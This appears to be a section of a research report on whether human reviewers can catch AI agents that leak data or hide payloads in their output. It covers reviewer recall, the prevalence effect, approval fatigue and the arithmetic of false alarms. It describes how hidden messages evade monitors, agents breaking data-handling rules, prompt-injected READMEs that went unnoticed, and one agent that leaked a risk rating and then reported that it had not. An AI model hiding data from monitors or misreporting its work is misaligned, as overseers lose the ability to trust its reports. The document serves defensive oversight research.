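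In a larger study, *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) used an online platform called JudgeGPT to collect 2,318 judgments of short news texts from 1,054 ordinary readers. On average, participants rated machine-written texts as no more machine-like than human-written ones. This held for all six models tested, including small ones that anyone can download. People who reported knowing more about fake news did somewhat better. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30.

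This study is less conclusive than its size suggests. About 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgments followed the same proportions, only about 46 were of human-written texts, so the study could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart. The paper's counts also conflict, because 1,054 participants judging at least five texts each would have made over 5,000 judgments, more than it reports. Still, its main finding fits what Russell and colleagues found among inexperienced readers. Together, the two studies suggest that most people can't recognise AI writing, but that some learn to through practice.

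Hiring those heavy chatbot users to review its agent's reports might not help an insurer, because they are skilled at telling AI writing from human writing, while the manager needs to tell AI writing with a hidden message from AI writing without one. Suppose an expert flags 92.7% of all AI-written text, and a hidden message doesn't change the features the expert relies on. The expert would then flag 92.7% of the reports with hidden messages and 92.7% of those without, which is no better than guessing.

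*STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) makes the same argument about software. Programs that detect AI-written text compare it with human writing, but finding a hidden payload may mean comparing two outputs of the same model. A program that is good at detecting AI-written text may therefore fail to find hidden payloads.

The skill might still transfer in part. Someone who has read hundreds of reports by the same agent may know its habits well enough to notice when its phrasing changes. This could help them detect a method that pushes the model towards words it would rarely choose, but not one that really does leave its word choices as likely as before. None of these studies tested experienced chatbot users on hidden messages, so it is unclear how much their skill would help against the cruder methods.

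Experts can fail even at recognising AI writing when its style changes. One of Russell and colleagues' five experts caught between 87% and 100% of the AI-written articles in each of the first three batches, but only 16.7% in the fourth, which came from a newer model, o1-pro. For the last batch, the researchers told the same model to write more like a human, and the expert caught none. This expert had relied too heavily on informal writing as a sign of a human author. The group's majority vote stayed almost perfect because the other four used different cues, which is a good reason to use several reviewers when there are cues to find.

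### From test panels to the manager's desk

The manager's conditions differ from those in these experiments in ways that could make detection easier or harder. A thirty-page report, for example, gives a reader far more text than a sentence or two, so if a method occasionally produces an odd word, the reader has many more chances to notice one. But if each departure from normal wording is too small to notice, reading more pages may not help, because people don't keep count of slightly unusual word choices over thousands of words, as software can.

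The newest model in Yan and Murawaki's test, Llama-2-7B, dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models. The researchers also let the models choose from their entire vocabulary, including very unlikely words, so the cover texts were probably strange in places too. An odd phrase would therefore have been little help to readers trying to spot the stego text. A word that didn't fit would stand out more in a polished report by a current model, but a current model can also write more polished stego text. The insurer would learn much more from a test using long business documents by current models than from another one using GPT-2.

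The test readers knew that some of the texts contained hidden messages. This made their job easier in one respect than that of the manager, who, like the forum users, has no such warning. The test readers also seem to have known or assumed that about half of the texts contained one, since they flagged between 45% and 52% of the texts by each model.

The readers achieved a recall of 47% only because they flagged about half of all the texts, so the figure does not show that human review would stop nearly half of all hidden messages. A manager who was also guessing, but sent back only one report in a hundred, would catch about one in a hundred of the reports with hidden messages.

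## How often do trained reviewers miss sensitive content that is not hidden?

Few people have tested whether reviewers can find hidden data in business documents, but researchers have checked the work of several professions that read documents before release. Officials clear old government files for the public, lawyers pick out the documents that a lawsuit requires, and clinicians remove patients' names from medical notes. All of them look for material that is in plain view.

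These results give a rough upper limit on how often reviewers would detect hidden data. To catch a customer's name in the claims report, the insurer's manager has to read the right line and realise that the name shouldn't be there. If the data is hidden, the manager can read and understand every line and still have nothing to recognise. The limit isn't strict, because crude hiding methods can leave odd wording that a reader notices without knowing the subject. But if professionals often miss visible material, an insurer has little reason to expect its reviewers to catch hidden material more often.

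Professionals often miss sensitive content even when it is not hidden. In the studies below, lawyers and clinicians caught between 25% and 94% of what they should have in a single reading.

### Nuclear information in declassified files

In the 1990s, US agencies opened large numbers of old records to the public under a presidential order. Some contained information about nuclear weapons, which the order didn't cover. Congress told the Department of Energy to look for these mistakes, so its staff re-read files at the National Archives that other agencies had cleared.

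In the first report, from the Department of Energy (1999), auditors examined about 948,000 pages and found some 14,890 pages of documents that agencies had released by mistake. Four of the five groups of files contained correctly marked nuclear records, so a reader could have caught those by checking the label.

The error rate in later audits varied widely. The Department of Energy found 489 documents with nuclear information in one batch of 1,281,000 pages. Its *Thirteenth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2003) lists another 109 in 1,266,000 pages. In early 2006 auditors found only nine pages in over 2.5 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006). Their next batch had 736 pages in about 465,000, according to Aftergood's *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures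 of Classified Info* (2006).

| Pages re-read | Documents found | Pages with nuclear information | Such pages per 100,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,281,000 | 489 | 574 | 45 | Department of Energy |
| 1,266,000 | 109 | 175 | 14 | Department of Energy |
| About 2,000,000 | 47 | 94 | 5 | Department of Energy |
| Over 2,500,000 | Not stated | 9 | Under 0.4 | FAS |
| About 465,000 | Not stated | 736 | 158 | Aftergood |

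The highest rate in the table is more than 400 times the lowest. Differences between the files probably explain much of this gap, since a box of army weapons papers is far more likely to contain nuclear information than a box of embassy correspondence.

The auditors also didn't choose files at random. According to the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions*, the law waives page-by-page review for records that are "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear information. Under the *Special Historical Records Review Plan (Supplement)* (2000), the department re-read public files that officials had not certified as highly unlikely to contain it. The plan excluded files that a specially trained reviewer had already read page by page. Those reviewers had to pass a five-day course, while other agency staff attended a half-day seminar. The audited files were therefore more likely than average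 to contain nuclear information, and no specially trained reviewer had yet read them page by page.

For this reason, the audits are weak evidence of how often a trained specialist misses something. They also don't give a miss rate for the original reviewers, because they count the pages those reviewers missed but not the pages they caught.

In the first row of the table, for example, the auditors found 574 missed pages. If the original reviewers had held back 5,000 other pages from the same files, their recall would have been about 90%. If they had held back 500, it would have been about 47%. An error rate of 45 pages in 100,000 is consistent with either figure. The auditors presumably missed some pages too, which would make the true number of errors higher.

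The audits do show how much reviewers depend on labels. Classification markings were wrong or missing on 470 of the 489 documents and 103 of the 109. The department thought this might have contributed to their release. An agent's report poses the same difficulty, because the agent can copy a fact from a record marked confidential without copying the marking.

The department also credited its training courses with reducing errors. When it checked 813,000 newly declassified pages, it found 45 documents that agencies had cleared by mistake, or about 5.5 per 100,000 pages, compared with 38 per 100,000 in the older files. But 338 of the 489 documents cleared by mistake in the older files came from a single series of Army files. Without that series, the older rate would be about 12 per 100,000, and the error rate would have fallen by roughly half rather than sevenfold. Training may well have helped,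 but the department was comparing different files, so the drop can't be attributed to training alone.

By 2006, auditors had found 2,766 documents in 204 million pages, at a cost of almost $8,000 per document. William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, told Aftergood's readers that the effort to recover weapons designs was understandable. But he thought the department should have concentrated on truly sensitive information instead of also withdrawing documents that contained little or none.

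### Lawyers looking for relevant documents

Studies of lawyers come closer to measuring recall. In a US lawsuit, each side can request relevant documents from the other, and teams of lawyers often read through huge collections to find them. A lawyer who misses a document withholds something that should have been handed over, which is the opposite of the insurer's worry. But both tasks require much the same skill, because the reader has to recognise the few items in a large collection that concern a particular subject.

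*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) used results from an annual research exercise that NIST organises. The documents were 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Lawyers wrote mock requests for documents on particular subjects. For each request, law students or professional document reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents. Research teams could appeal against any judgement they thought was wrong, and a senior lawyer decided the appeals.

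The table gives the first readers' results for the study's five requests. Precision is the share of flagged documents that were relevant. In the invented example of 1,000 reports, the reviewer flagged 170, 80 of which were relevant, so the precision was 47%.

| Subject of the request | First readers | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" commodity deals | Law students | 75.6% | 5.0% |
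| Deals under a particular accounting rule | Law students | 79.9% | 26.7% |
| Whether the company would meet its financial forecasts | Professionals | 25.2% | 12.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | Professionals | 36.9% | 25.5% |
| Fantasy football and betting on football | Professionals | 79.0% | 89.0% |

The average recall was 59.3%. The professionals and the students worked on different requests, so the professionals' two low scores don't show that students are better readers. The subject seems to have mattered a lot. Most people can recognise an email about football, but the forecasts request covered any discussion of whether the company "had met, or could, would, or might meet" its plans. An instruction to stop "anything sensitive" is at least as vague as the forecasts request.

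Many of the mistakes were simple. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professionals had missed on the football and document-destruction requests, and judged that 65% were relevant on any reasonable reading. In one of these, an email, the writer planned to be shredding until 11 a.m., but a professional had marked it as unrelated to destroying documents. Another 31%, including an automatic warning to delete old emails from a full mailbox, were relevant under the written guidelines, and the remaining 4% were debatable.

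The 65% probably overstates how obvious missed documents usually are. The 211 included only documents that a competing team had found and the senior lawyer had accepted, so the most doubtful cases may never have reached the list. Grossman and Cormack also sorted the documents themselves, and Cormack had worked on one of the competing methods. Even so, the shredding email is hard to explain as a difference of opinion.

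The competing teams used software to choose which documents people should read. On average, they read only 1.9% of the collection for each request and achieved 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision. Grossman and Cormack had picked two of the eleven teams, expecting those two to do well. The overall difference in recall between these teams and the first readers was not statistically significant, but the difference in precision was very large. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that software can save lawyers from reading irrelevant documents than that it finds more relevant ones.

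The first readers' measured recall may be somewhat too high. The exercise counted a wrong judgement as correct if nobody appealed against it. The sample also contained a higher share of relevant documents than the full collection, and Grossman and Cormack suspected that readers would have become bored and missed more if relevant documents had been rarer.

Lawyers also disagree about what they are looking for. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, studied the US Justice Department's investigation of Verizon's purchase of the phone company MCI, for which 225 lawyers had reviewed 1.6 million documents in about four months. Around two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers were given the same random sample of 5,000 documents, and each team re-read it without knowing the original decisions.

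The original lawyers had marked 488 of the 5,000 documents as relevant. The first new team flagged 48.8% of those, and the second flagged 53.9%. The new teams also flagged 21.5% and 26.0% of the documents that the original lawyers had marked irrelevant.

Each new team agreed with the original decision on more than 70% of the documents, but someone who marked every document irrelevant would have agreed on 90%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was only 0.24 between the two new teams. It was between 0.75 and 0.82 for the specialists in *AgentLeak*, who decided which fields of a record a task required. Their question was narrower, which may explain much of the difference.

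When experts disagree this much, recall depends on whose answers count as right. Oot, who was also a senior lawyer at Verizon, settled the 1,487 disagreements between the two new teams. Grossman and Cormack treated those decisions as correct and calculated a recall of 77.1% for the first team and 83.6% for the second. These figures are probably too high, because any mistake that both teams made counts as a correct answer. The same teams therefore caught about half or about four-fifths of the relevant documents, depending on the standard.

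The insurer's manager could have the same problem. If the compliance and claims departments would stop different reports, the manager's recall has no single true value, however carefully the manager reads.

### Names and dates in nurses' notes

Medical notes offer a clearer test because reviewers have a list of what to look for. US health privacy law specifies 18 kinds of information that can identify a patient, including names, phone numbers and most dates. One way for a hospital to share notes with researchers is to remove everything on the list.

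Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008), in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, measured how well clinicians find details that could identify someone. Three clinicians separately marked these details in 2,434 intensive-care nurses' notes, about 334,000 words in all. Software then searched for any they had missed, and a fourth clinician settled disagreements. The final list had 1,779 items, including 211 that the researchers had inserted, partly to make the task harder.

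The table shows the share of those items that the clinicians caught. For two or three clinicians, an item counts as caught if any of them marked it.

| Clinicians | Lowest recall | Average recall | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 81% | 94% |
| Two | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| Three | 98% | 98% | 99% |

The clinicians did much better than the lawyers and rarely marked anything by mistake, with an average precision of 98% for a single reader. But an average clinician working alone would have missed about 340 of the 1,779 items in the notes, and the weakest would have missed about 660. A hospital that relied on one reader could not easily tell whether that reader was average or weak.

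More readers clearly help, though less than simple arithmetic suggests. If two clinicians each missed 19% of the items independently, they would both miss:

0.19 × 0.19 ≈ 0.036

If clinicians missed items independently, two clinicians would both miss 3.6% of them, and three would all miss about 0.7%. The actual figures were about 6% and 2%, so the clinicians tended to miss some of the same items.

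An insurer could use this result directly for visible data. If a report contains customers' names, two people checking it separately should catch many that one would miss. A second reader doesn't help with a well-hidden payload, however, because neither reader can see any sign of it.

Software did well on this task even in 2008. Neamatullah and colleagues' program caught 96.7% of the items in the notes they had used to develop it, and an estimated 94.3% in new notes. About a quarter of what it removed from the development notes was harmless. The researchers had given it lists of patients' and staff members' names, a large advantage that an insurer with a customer database would also have. They still thought the program was probably not accurate enough for releasing medical records to the public.

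A more recent program, which uses a neural network of the type used in today's language models, looked for names in 5,042 British reports of side effects from medicines. According to *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, it caught 87% of the names, with a precision of 55%. It found 94% of names longer than three characters but only 75% of shorter ones. Its recall was lower than the 2008 program's, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the programs worked on different text. Names were also extremely rare in the side-effect reports, making up only 179 of about 263,000 words or parts of words.

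### Facts that no single sentence gives away

Removing every identifier on a list may not make a record anonymous, because a reader can combine the remaining details to identify someone. Neamatullah and colleagues describe earlier tests by the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney in which a program found 98% to 100% of the explicit identifiers in letters and notes, but the records were still not reliably anonymous.

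The notes that Neamatullah and colleagues used contained details that could help identify a patient even though the law allows them to stay. For example, a nurse might write that a patient had heart bypass surgery in 1996. Only a limited number of people had that operation that year, and fewer still later ended up in the same hospital. The researchers therefore removed years, doctors' names and hospital wards. About 36% of the 1,779 items on their list, or some 640, were things the law did not require them to remove, so a clinician who followed the law perfectly would have left those in place.

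An invented example shows how quickly harmless details add up. Suppose a company with 400 employees runs a baking contest, and the winner asks to stay anonymous. The staff newsletter mentions that the winner joined this year, works on the third floor and cycles to work. One employee in ten joined this year, one in eight works on the third floor, and one in five cycles. If these traits are unrelated, the number of employees who fit all three is about:

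400 × 1/10 × 1/8 × 1/5 = 1

An editor checking the newsletter for names would find none. To notice that the three details could identify someone, the editor would need to consider them together and know roughly how many colleagues each one fits. This is harder if the details appear in three different issues, because the editor approves one issue at a time, while a curious colleague can keep all three.

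The Department of Energy had the same worry about nuclear weapons. It warned that foreign intelligence services could combine small details from separate documents, and that even minor ones might help a country develop a bomb. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would justify withholding almost anything. An insurer, for example, would have to withhold most of its reports if it held back every one containing a detail that might someday help identify a customer. FAS criticised the audits for being "predicated on absolute risk avoidance", however old or harmless the information was, and for disrupting historians' access to the archives.

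A manager with the right background, or a language model that judges meaning, can still catch the more obvious leaks by implication. These leaks are harder to rule out than names in plain view, mainly because neither reviewer has all the information an outsider may already have.

### Agents that share too much in ordinary work

The evidence so far comes from documents that people wrote. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes have tested how AI agents handle sensitive records in ordinary office tasks, with no attacker involved.

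The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (January 2026) reports the results of their first round. Three models each attempted 11 tasks ten times at both institutes, for 660 runs in total. In Singapore's runs, the best model followed all the data-handling rules 57% of the time and the worst 14%. In Korea's, the same two models did so 35% and 3% of the time.

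The second round, published in June 2026, had 12 tasks and a more careful design. Baek, Noh and colleagues describe one of the tasks in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The agent had to schedule a meeting with another company and email everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that previous meeting included a reminder to decide whether to sue the other company. A good assistant would send the reminder only to colleagues.

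In another task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded to know who the supplier was and what it charged. In every one of Singapore's runs, two of the three models handled the delivery enquiry perfectly but broke at least one data-handling rule. Someone checking only whether the customer got a correct answer would have missed these violations.

Across both institutes, 287 of the 678 runs that could be scored for safety (42%) broke at least one rule. Some rules concerned emails between colleagues or data that the agent didn't need to look at, so 42% isn't the rate at which data reached outsiders. Most runs followed most of the rules. But a manager can't assume that an agent's work is free of visible leaks just because nobody has attacked it.

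The manager also can't rely on the agent's account of what it did. In one refund case, the agent noted that the customer's internal risk rating was for supervisors only. It then sent the rating to the customer and reported that it hadn't revealed it. A manager who read only the agent's summary would have missed the mistake, which was obvious in the message.

The institutes also compared how people and a language model judged whether an agent had mishandled data. In the first round, people checked about a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the model on 18% of the safety scores at both institutes. Some disagreements arose because the model counted opening a sensitive file as a leak, even when nothing left the system. The model also sometimes used its own criteria for what was sensitive instead of the rules for the task.

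In the second round, people and the model disagreed on one of 192 safety judgements (0.5%) in Singapore's runs and nine of 192 (4.7%) in Korea's. The institutes had worked to make the questions narrow and factual. For example, they would ask whether an email contained a password-like key for a computer service, rather than whether it contained sensitive information. That probably explains part of the improvement, but the tasks and the tested models had also changed.

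The high agreement is less impressive here because most of the answers were "safe". Agents in Korea's runs met about 87% of the safety rules that applied, so a judge who passed everything would have matched the model's scores about 87% of the time. The sample was also small, with about 36 runs from each institute. Baek and colleagues recommend that people check the model's judgements when the stakes are high or the case is subtle.

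One of the disagreements shows why a run with no leaks can mislead. An agent had to summarise a set of software problems without revealing the secrets in their descriptions, but it read only the titles. The model marked the secrets as protected. The human reviewer thought the run gave no evidence about safety, since the agent had never seen any secrets.

The people and the model in these tests had a full record of the agent's actions and a specific list of questions, both of which the insurer's manager usually lacks. The insurer could provide them, and they would probably help a lot with finding customer names or policy numbers. Writing a useful question about a hidden payload is much harder, because the manager would need to know what to look for in text that seems normal.

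## What do rarity, length and volume do to a reviewer?

The clinicians who searched nurses' notes for identifying details had something to find about every 190 words, whereas the insurer's manager could approve reports for years without receiving one that carries a hidden payload. People tend to miss more when there is less to find, and their misses tend to increase during a long session. At high volume, even a fresh and careful reader will find that nearly every flag is a false alarm, because nearly all the documents contain no hidden data.

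### When the thing to find is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a mock baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the bags did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

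People who rarely find a target stop looking sooner. They also want stronger evidence before they report one, and *How one block of trials influences the next* attributes most of the effect of rarity to this stricter standard. The stricter standard explains why false alarms usually fall while misses rise.

Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancers are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes an experiment that added 50 positive and 50 negative breast scans to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 scans in a single session. A much higher percentage of the cancers was missed in the normal workload than in the session, where half the scans were positive. The scans were the same, so harder images can't explain the gap.

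People can miss far more targets when the targets are even rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

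Concealed text seems to be about that rare in at least one public setting. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined two million READMEs, the introductory files for software projects, and found 1,864 projects, or about 0.09%, with concealed text that could steer an AI agent. Some of that text was not meant as an attack, so the malicious share was lower. Agents read these files, and the rate in documents they send out could be very different.

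### Does the effect carry over to reading?

The closest test is an email study, *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), in which people did simulated office work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each participant at that rate saw only three attacks, so the results are weak evidence about any one person, but the group results followed the pattern from baggage screening.

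*An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023), a master's thesis, later tried to repeat the finding and failed. It used real emails, and phishing messages made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of them, depending on the group. Miss rates did not differ significantly between the groups. That doesn't rule out an effect, especially since people at the lowest rate again had few attacks to find, but it leaves the evidence on reading tasks mixed.

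There are good reasons to expect reviewing reports to resemble visual screening in some ways. In classic vigilance experiments, a signal appears only briefly. In screening tasks, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays in view until the examiner moves on. The reader of a report also decides when to stop, and a long run of clean reports encourages stopping early. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, treat overlooking a typo and overlooking a cyclist as the same kind of failure, in which people look at something and don't see it.

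But someone searching for a letter T knows exactly what to look for, unlike a reviewer searching for a hidden payload. Reading also depends on meaning and expectation in ways that searching a suitcase doesn't. Researchers disagree about whether already knowing a text helps people proofread it, according to *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*. Rarity probably makes document reviewers miss more, but their miss rate wouldn't necessarily rise from 7% to 30%.

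Length has a similar effect in visual search. People looking for a T among other letters missed it more often when there were 36 letters than when there were 18 (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024, *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*). They also missed 31% of targets in crowded clusters, compared with 22% of those standing apart. A customer's name is probably easier to miss in a dense appendix than in a short email.

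### Hundreds of approvals

Claude Code provides the most direct recent evidence on how people check an agent's actions. By default, it originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

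An approval rate of 97% doesn't necessarily mean reviewers are careless. If 99 commands in 100 are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they read some of what they're shown. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different one, so this comparison can't show how many commands they should have rejected.

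Anthropic ran a much more informative experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who clicked through requests fastest may account for part of the drop. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, and developers might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, a refusal rate of 13.6% is very low for an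 obviously dangerous command.

Reviewers do better when there is more to catch. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Judging by the study's figures, participants who had to approve or block each action individually blocked about 60% of those seven.

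Another group set a rule in advance for each kind of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Most had chosen "ask", which meant they had to decide later, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The two experiments differ too much to show that rarity caused the gap between 60% and 13.6%, but in both, people approved a large share of what they were supposed to stop.

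Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear, so even an attentive user had little basis for judging it. A few reports involved both problems.

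Users can approve actions automatically and still supervise their agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's usage data suggests experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Interrupting works for a long coding task that the user can watch, but not once the agent has emailed a report.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

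Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a usually reliable system produces. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The manager mainly risks errors of omission, because after fifty sound reports, the fifty-first seems safe when nothing has drawn attention to it.

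Measured rates of automation bias are often modest. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. But the study measured only errors of commission, so it doesn't show how often people overlook something an AI system fails to mention.

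The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. A manager who can approve a report with one click, but must write an explanation to send it back, has the same incentive.

People who work with an agent may not be thinking about security. *Are You Sure?* (2026) argues that someone who delegates a task mainly wants to know whether it is done, while someone who opens an unexpected email is more likely to wonder whether it is safe.

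In *You Told Me to Do It* (March 2026), Kao, Li and colleagues built a collection of 500 README files to test whether planted instructions could make agents leak private data. They then gave 15 people from a European university three files each, for 45 reviews in all. The instructions in these files were readable sentences that resembled ordinary setup guidance. The researchers asked the reviewers to point out anything that needed clarifying, revising or removing, without telling them to look for an attack.

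None of the 15 readers identified the planted instructions as suspicious. In 24 of the 45 reviews, the reader noticed nothing abnormal, and in 18 the reader complained only about grammar or awkward phrasing. In the other three, the reader reported a vague sense that something was inappropriate.

With only 15 people, a result of zero is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 18%. Most participants had technical backgrounds, but they weren't professional security reviewers, and Kao and colleagues recommend a further test in which people know they are looking for suspicious instructions. The study also tested text going into an agent, while the insurer's manager reads text coming out. But checking a file for clarity is much like checking a report's figures, and in both cases a reader can do the assigned job well and still miss a leak.

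### Five hundred false alarms for half a catch

Suppose an organisation's agents send 10,000 documents a day, and one carries a hidden payload. A reviewer catches 50% of such documents and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones. On an average day:

payloads caught = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Every two days, the reviewer catches one output with hidden data and raises about 1,000 false alarms. On a laboratory test where half the items contained hidden data, the same person would score 72.5%, well above the readers' scores in Yan and Murawaki's experiment. A reviewer who flagged 5% of outputs at random would make one catch every 20 days, along with about 10,000 false alarms.

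At five minutes per document, reading 10,000 documents takes about 833 hours, or a full working day for 104 people. Somebody then has to investigate the 500 flags, and may well clear the one real case if the payload leaves no visible sign.

The table shows how the result changes with a second reader or with sampling. It assumes for now that two readers make their mistakes independently. In the last row, the organisation picks the riskiest 5% of documents, such as those written by agents that read both customer records and outside web pages. This group contains 80% of the payloads.

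| Arrangement | Payloads caught per day | False alarms per day | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, every document | 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Two readers, either can flag | 0.75 | 975 | 1,300 |
| Two readers, both must flag | 0.25 | 25 | 100 |
| One reader, random 5% sample | 0.025 | 25 | 1,000 |
| One reader, riskiest 5% | 0.4 | 25 | 62 |

A second reader can raise recall or cut false alarms, but not both at once. Random sampling saves work without making a flag any more trustworthy. It does have some value against a leak that happens every day, because the chance of at least one catch in 30 days is:

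1 − 0.975³⁰ ≈ 53%

That isn't very reassuring if the secret is a short encryption key, which only has to leak once. Sampling by risk works much better because it makes payloads less rare in the output that people read. But the 80% figure is invented, and an organisation that has never found a payload can't check it.

Two readers' mistakes aren't really independent, as the clinicians' shared misses showed. The study of people looking for a T measured this more directly by showing each display twice to the same person. Someone who missed half of the targets would miss a quarter of them both times if misses were pure chance, and half of them both times if the display entirely determined the misses. The results were 20% of the way from pure chance to the other extreme for isolated targets, and 30% of the way for crowded ones.

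Applied to the two readers in the table, the 30% figure gives:

chance that both miss = 0.25 + 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.325

Their combined recall would then be 67.5%, not 75%. Two different people may share fewer mistakes than one person looking twice, so the loss could be smaller. But in an earlier experiment that Wolfe and colleagues describe, people repeated more misses when the target was faint, and a hidden payload is an extremely faint target.

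If half of all payloads cause odd wording that every reader notices and the other half leave no sign, each reader has a recall of 50%. Two readers together also have a recall of 50%, because they catch the same half. Adding the second reader could still nearly double the number of false alarms.

### Remedies for inattention

Airports already test screeners by projecting a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then telling them it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried the same idea with letters. In one experiment, planted targets with feedback raised detection of real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

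The benefit didn't extend beyond the kind of item planted. When people were looking for two letters and only one of them was planted, they got no better at finding the other. Planting fake customer names in draft reports might therefore help the insurer's reviewers find real customer names, but it is unlikely to help them find hidden payloads. To plant fake payloads, the insurer would need to know what an attacker's would look like.

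Other studies are less encouraging about planting test items. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in earlier work, bursts of frequent targets with feedback also increased false alarms. At 10,000 documents a day, a one-percentage-point rise in the false-alarm rate would mean another 100 false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. An organisation can still use planted items to measure its reviewers' recall, at least for visible data.

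Making people search longer or more thoroughly has mostly failed to remove the prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues list several unsuccessful attempts, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the screen a person hadn't looked at. Recording people on video improved their detection overall, but they still did worse on rare targets. Warnings may not help either. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes an experiment in which errors depended on how common targets really were, regardless of how common the instructions said they were, although the participants may not have believed the instructions.

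Letting reviewers take back an answer is cheaper. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct a hasty response. An insurer could hold approved reports for a few minutes before sending them, so that managers could withdraw an approval. This would help a manager who realised they had approved a report too quickly, but not one who read the whole report and saw nothing wrong.

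Rotating reviewers has only indirect support. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that shorter sessions would help, but the company did not report whether a break restores attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited budget and argues that reviewers who receive fewer requests will read each one more carefully, but its results come from a model of fatigue, not tests on people. Sending reviewers less material is probably better than rotating them through the same volume, as long as the material is selected sensibly.

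AI-assisted reading has the largest measured effect. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw, and its performance did not change with session length. It blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed. These commands were visibly dangerous, so the 89% does not measure how well the check detects hidden payloads.

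Software that removes most attacks can also make human reviewers worse at catching the rest, because people miss a larger share of attacks when attacks are rarer. Sawyer and Hancock call this the prevalence paradox. An earlier version of Anthropic's check, for example, missed 5.7% of artificial exfiltration attempts and wrongly stopped 0.4% of real, innocent actions. At those rates, if one action in 10,000 were an exfiltration attempt, a person reviewing the actions the check let through would see about one attempt in every 175,000.

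Reviewing the actions that the software stopped would be a much better use of a person's time. There would be about 40 innocent actions a day, and roughly one stopped action in 43 would be a real attempt. The reviewer could reach a verdict before seeing the software's reasons, since asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance on AI advice. Withholding the agent's own account of its work would also help. Anthropic's automated check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

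## Do automated detectors that read only the text do better?

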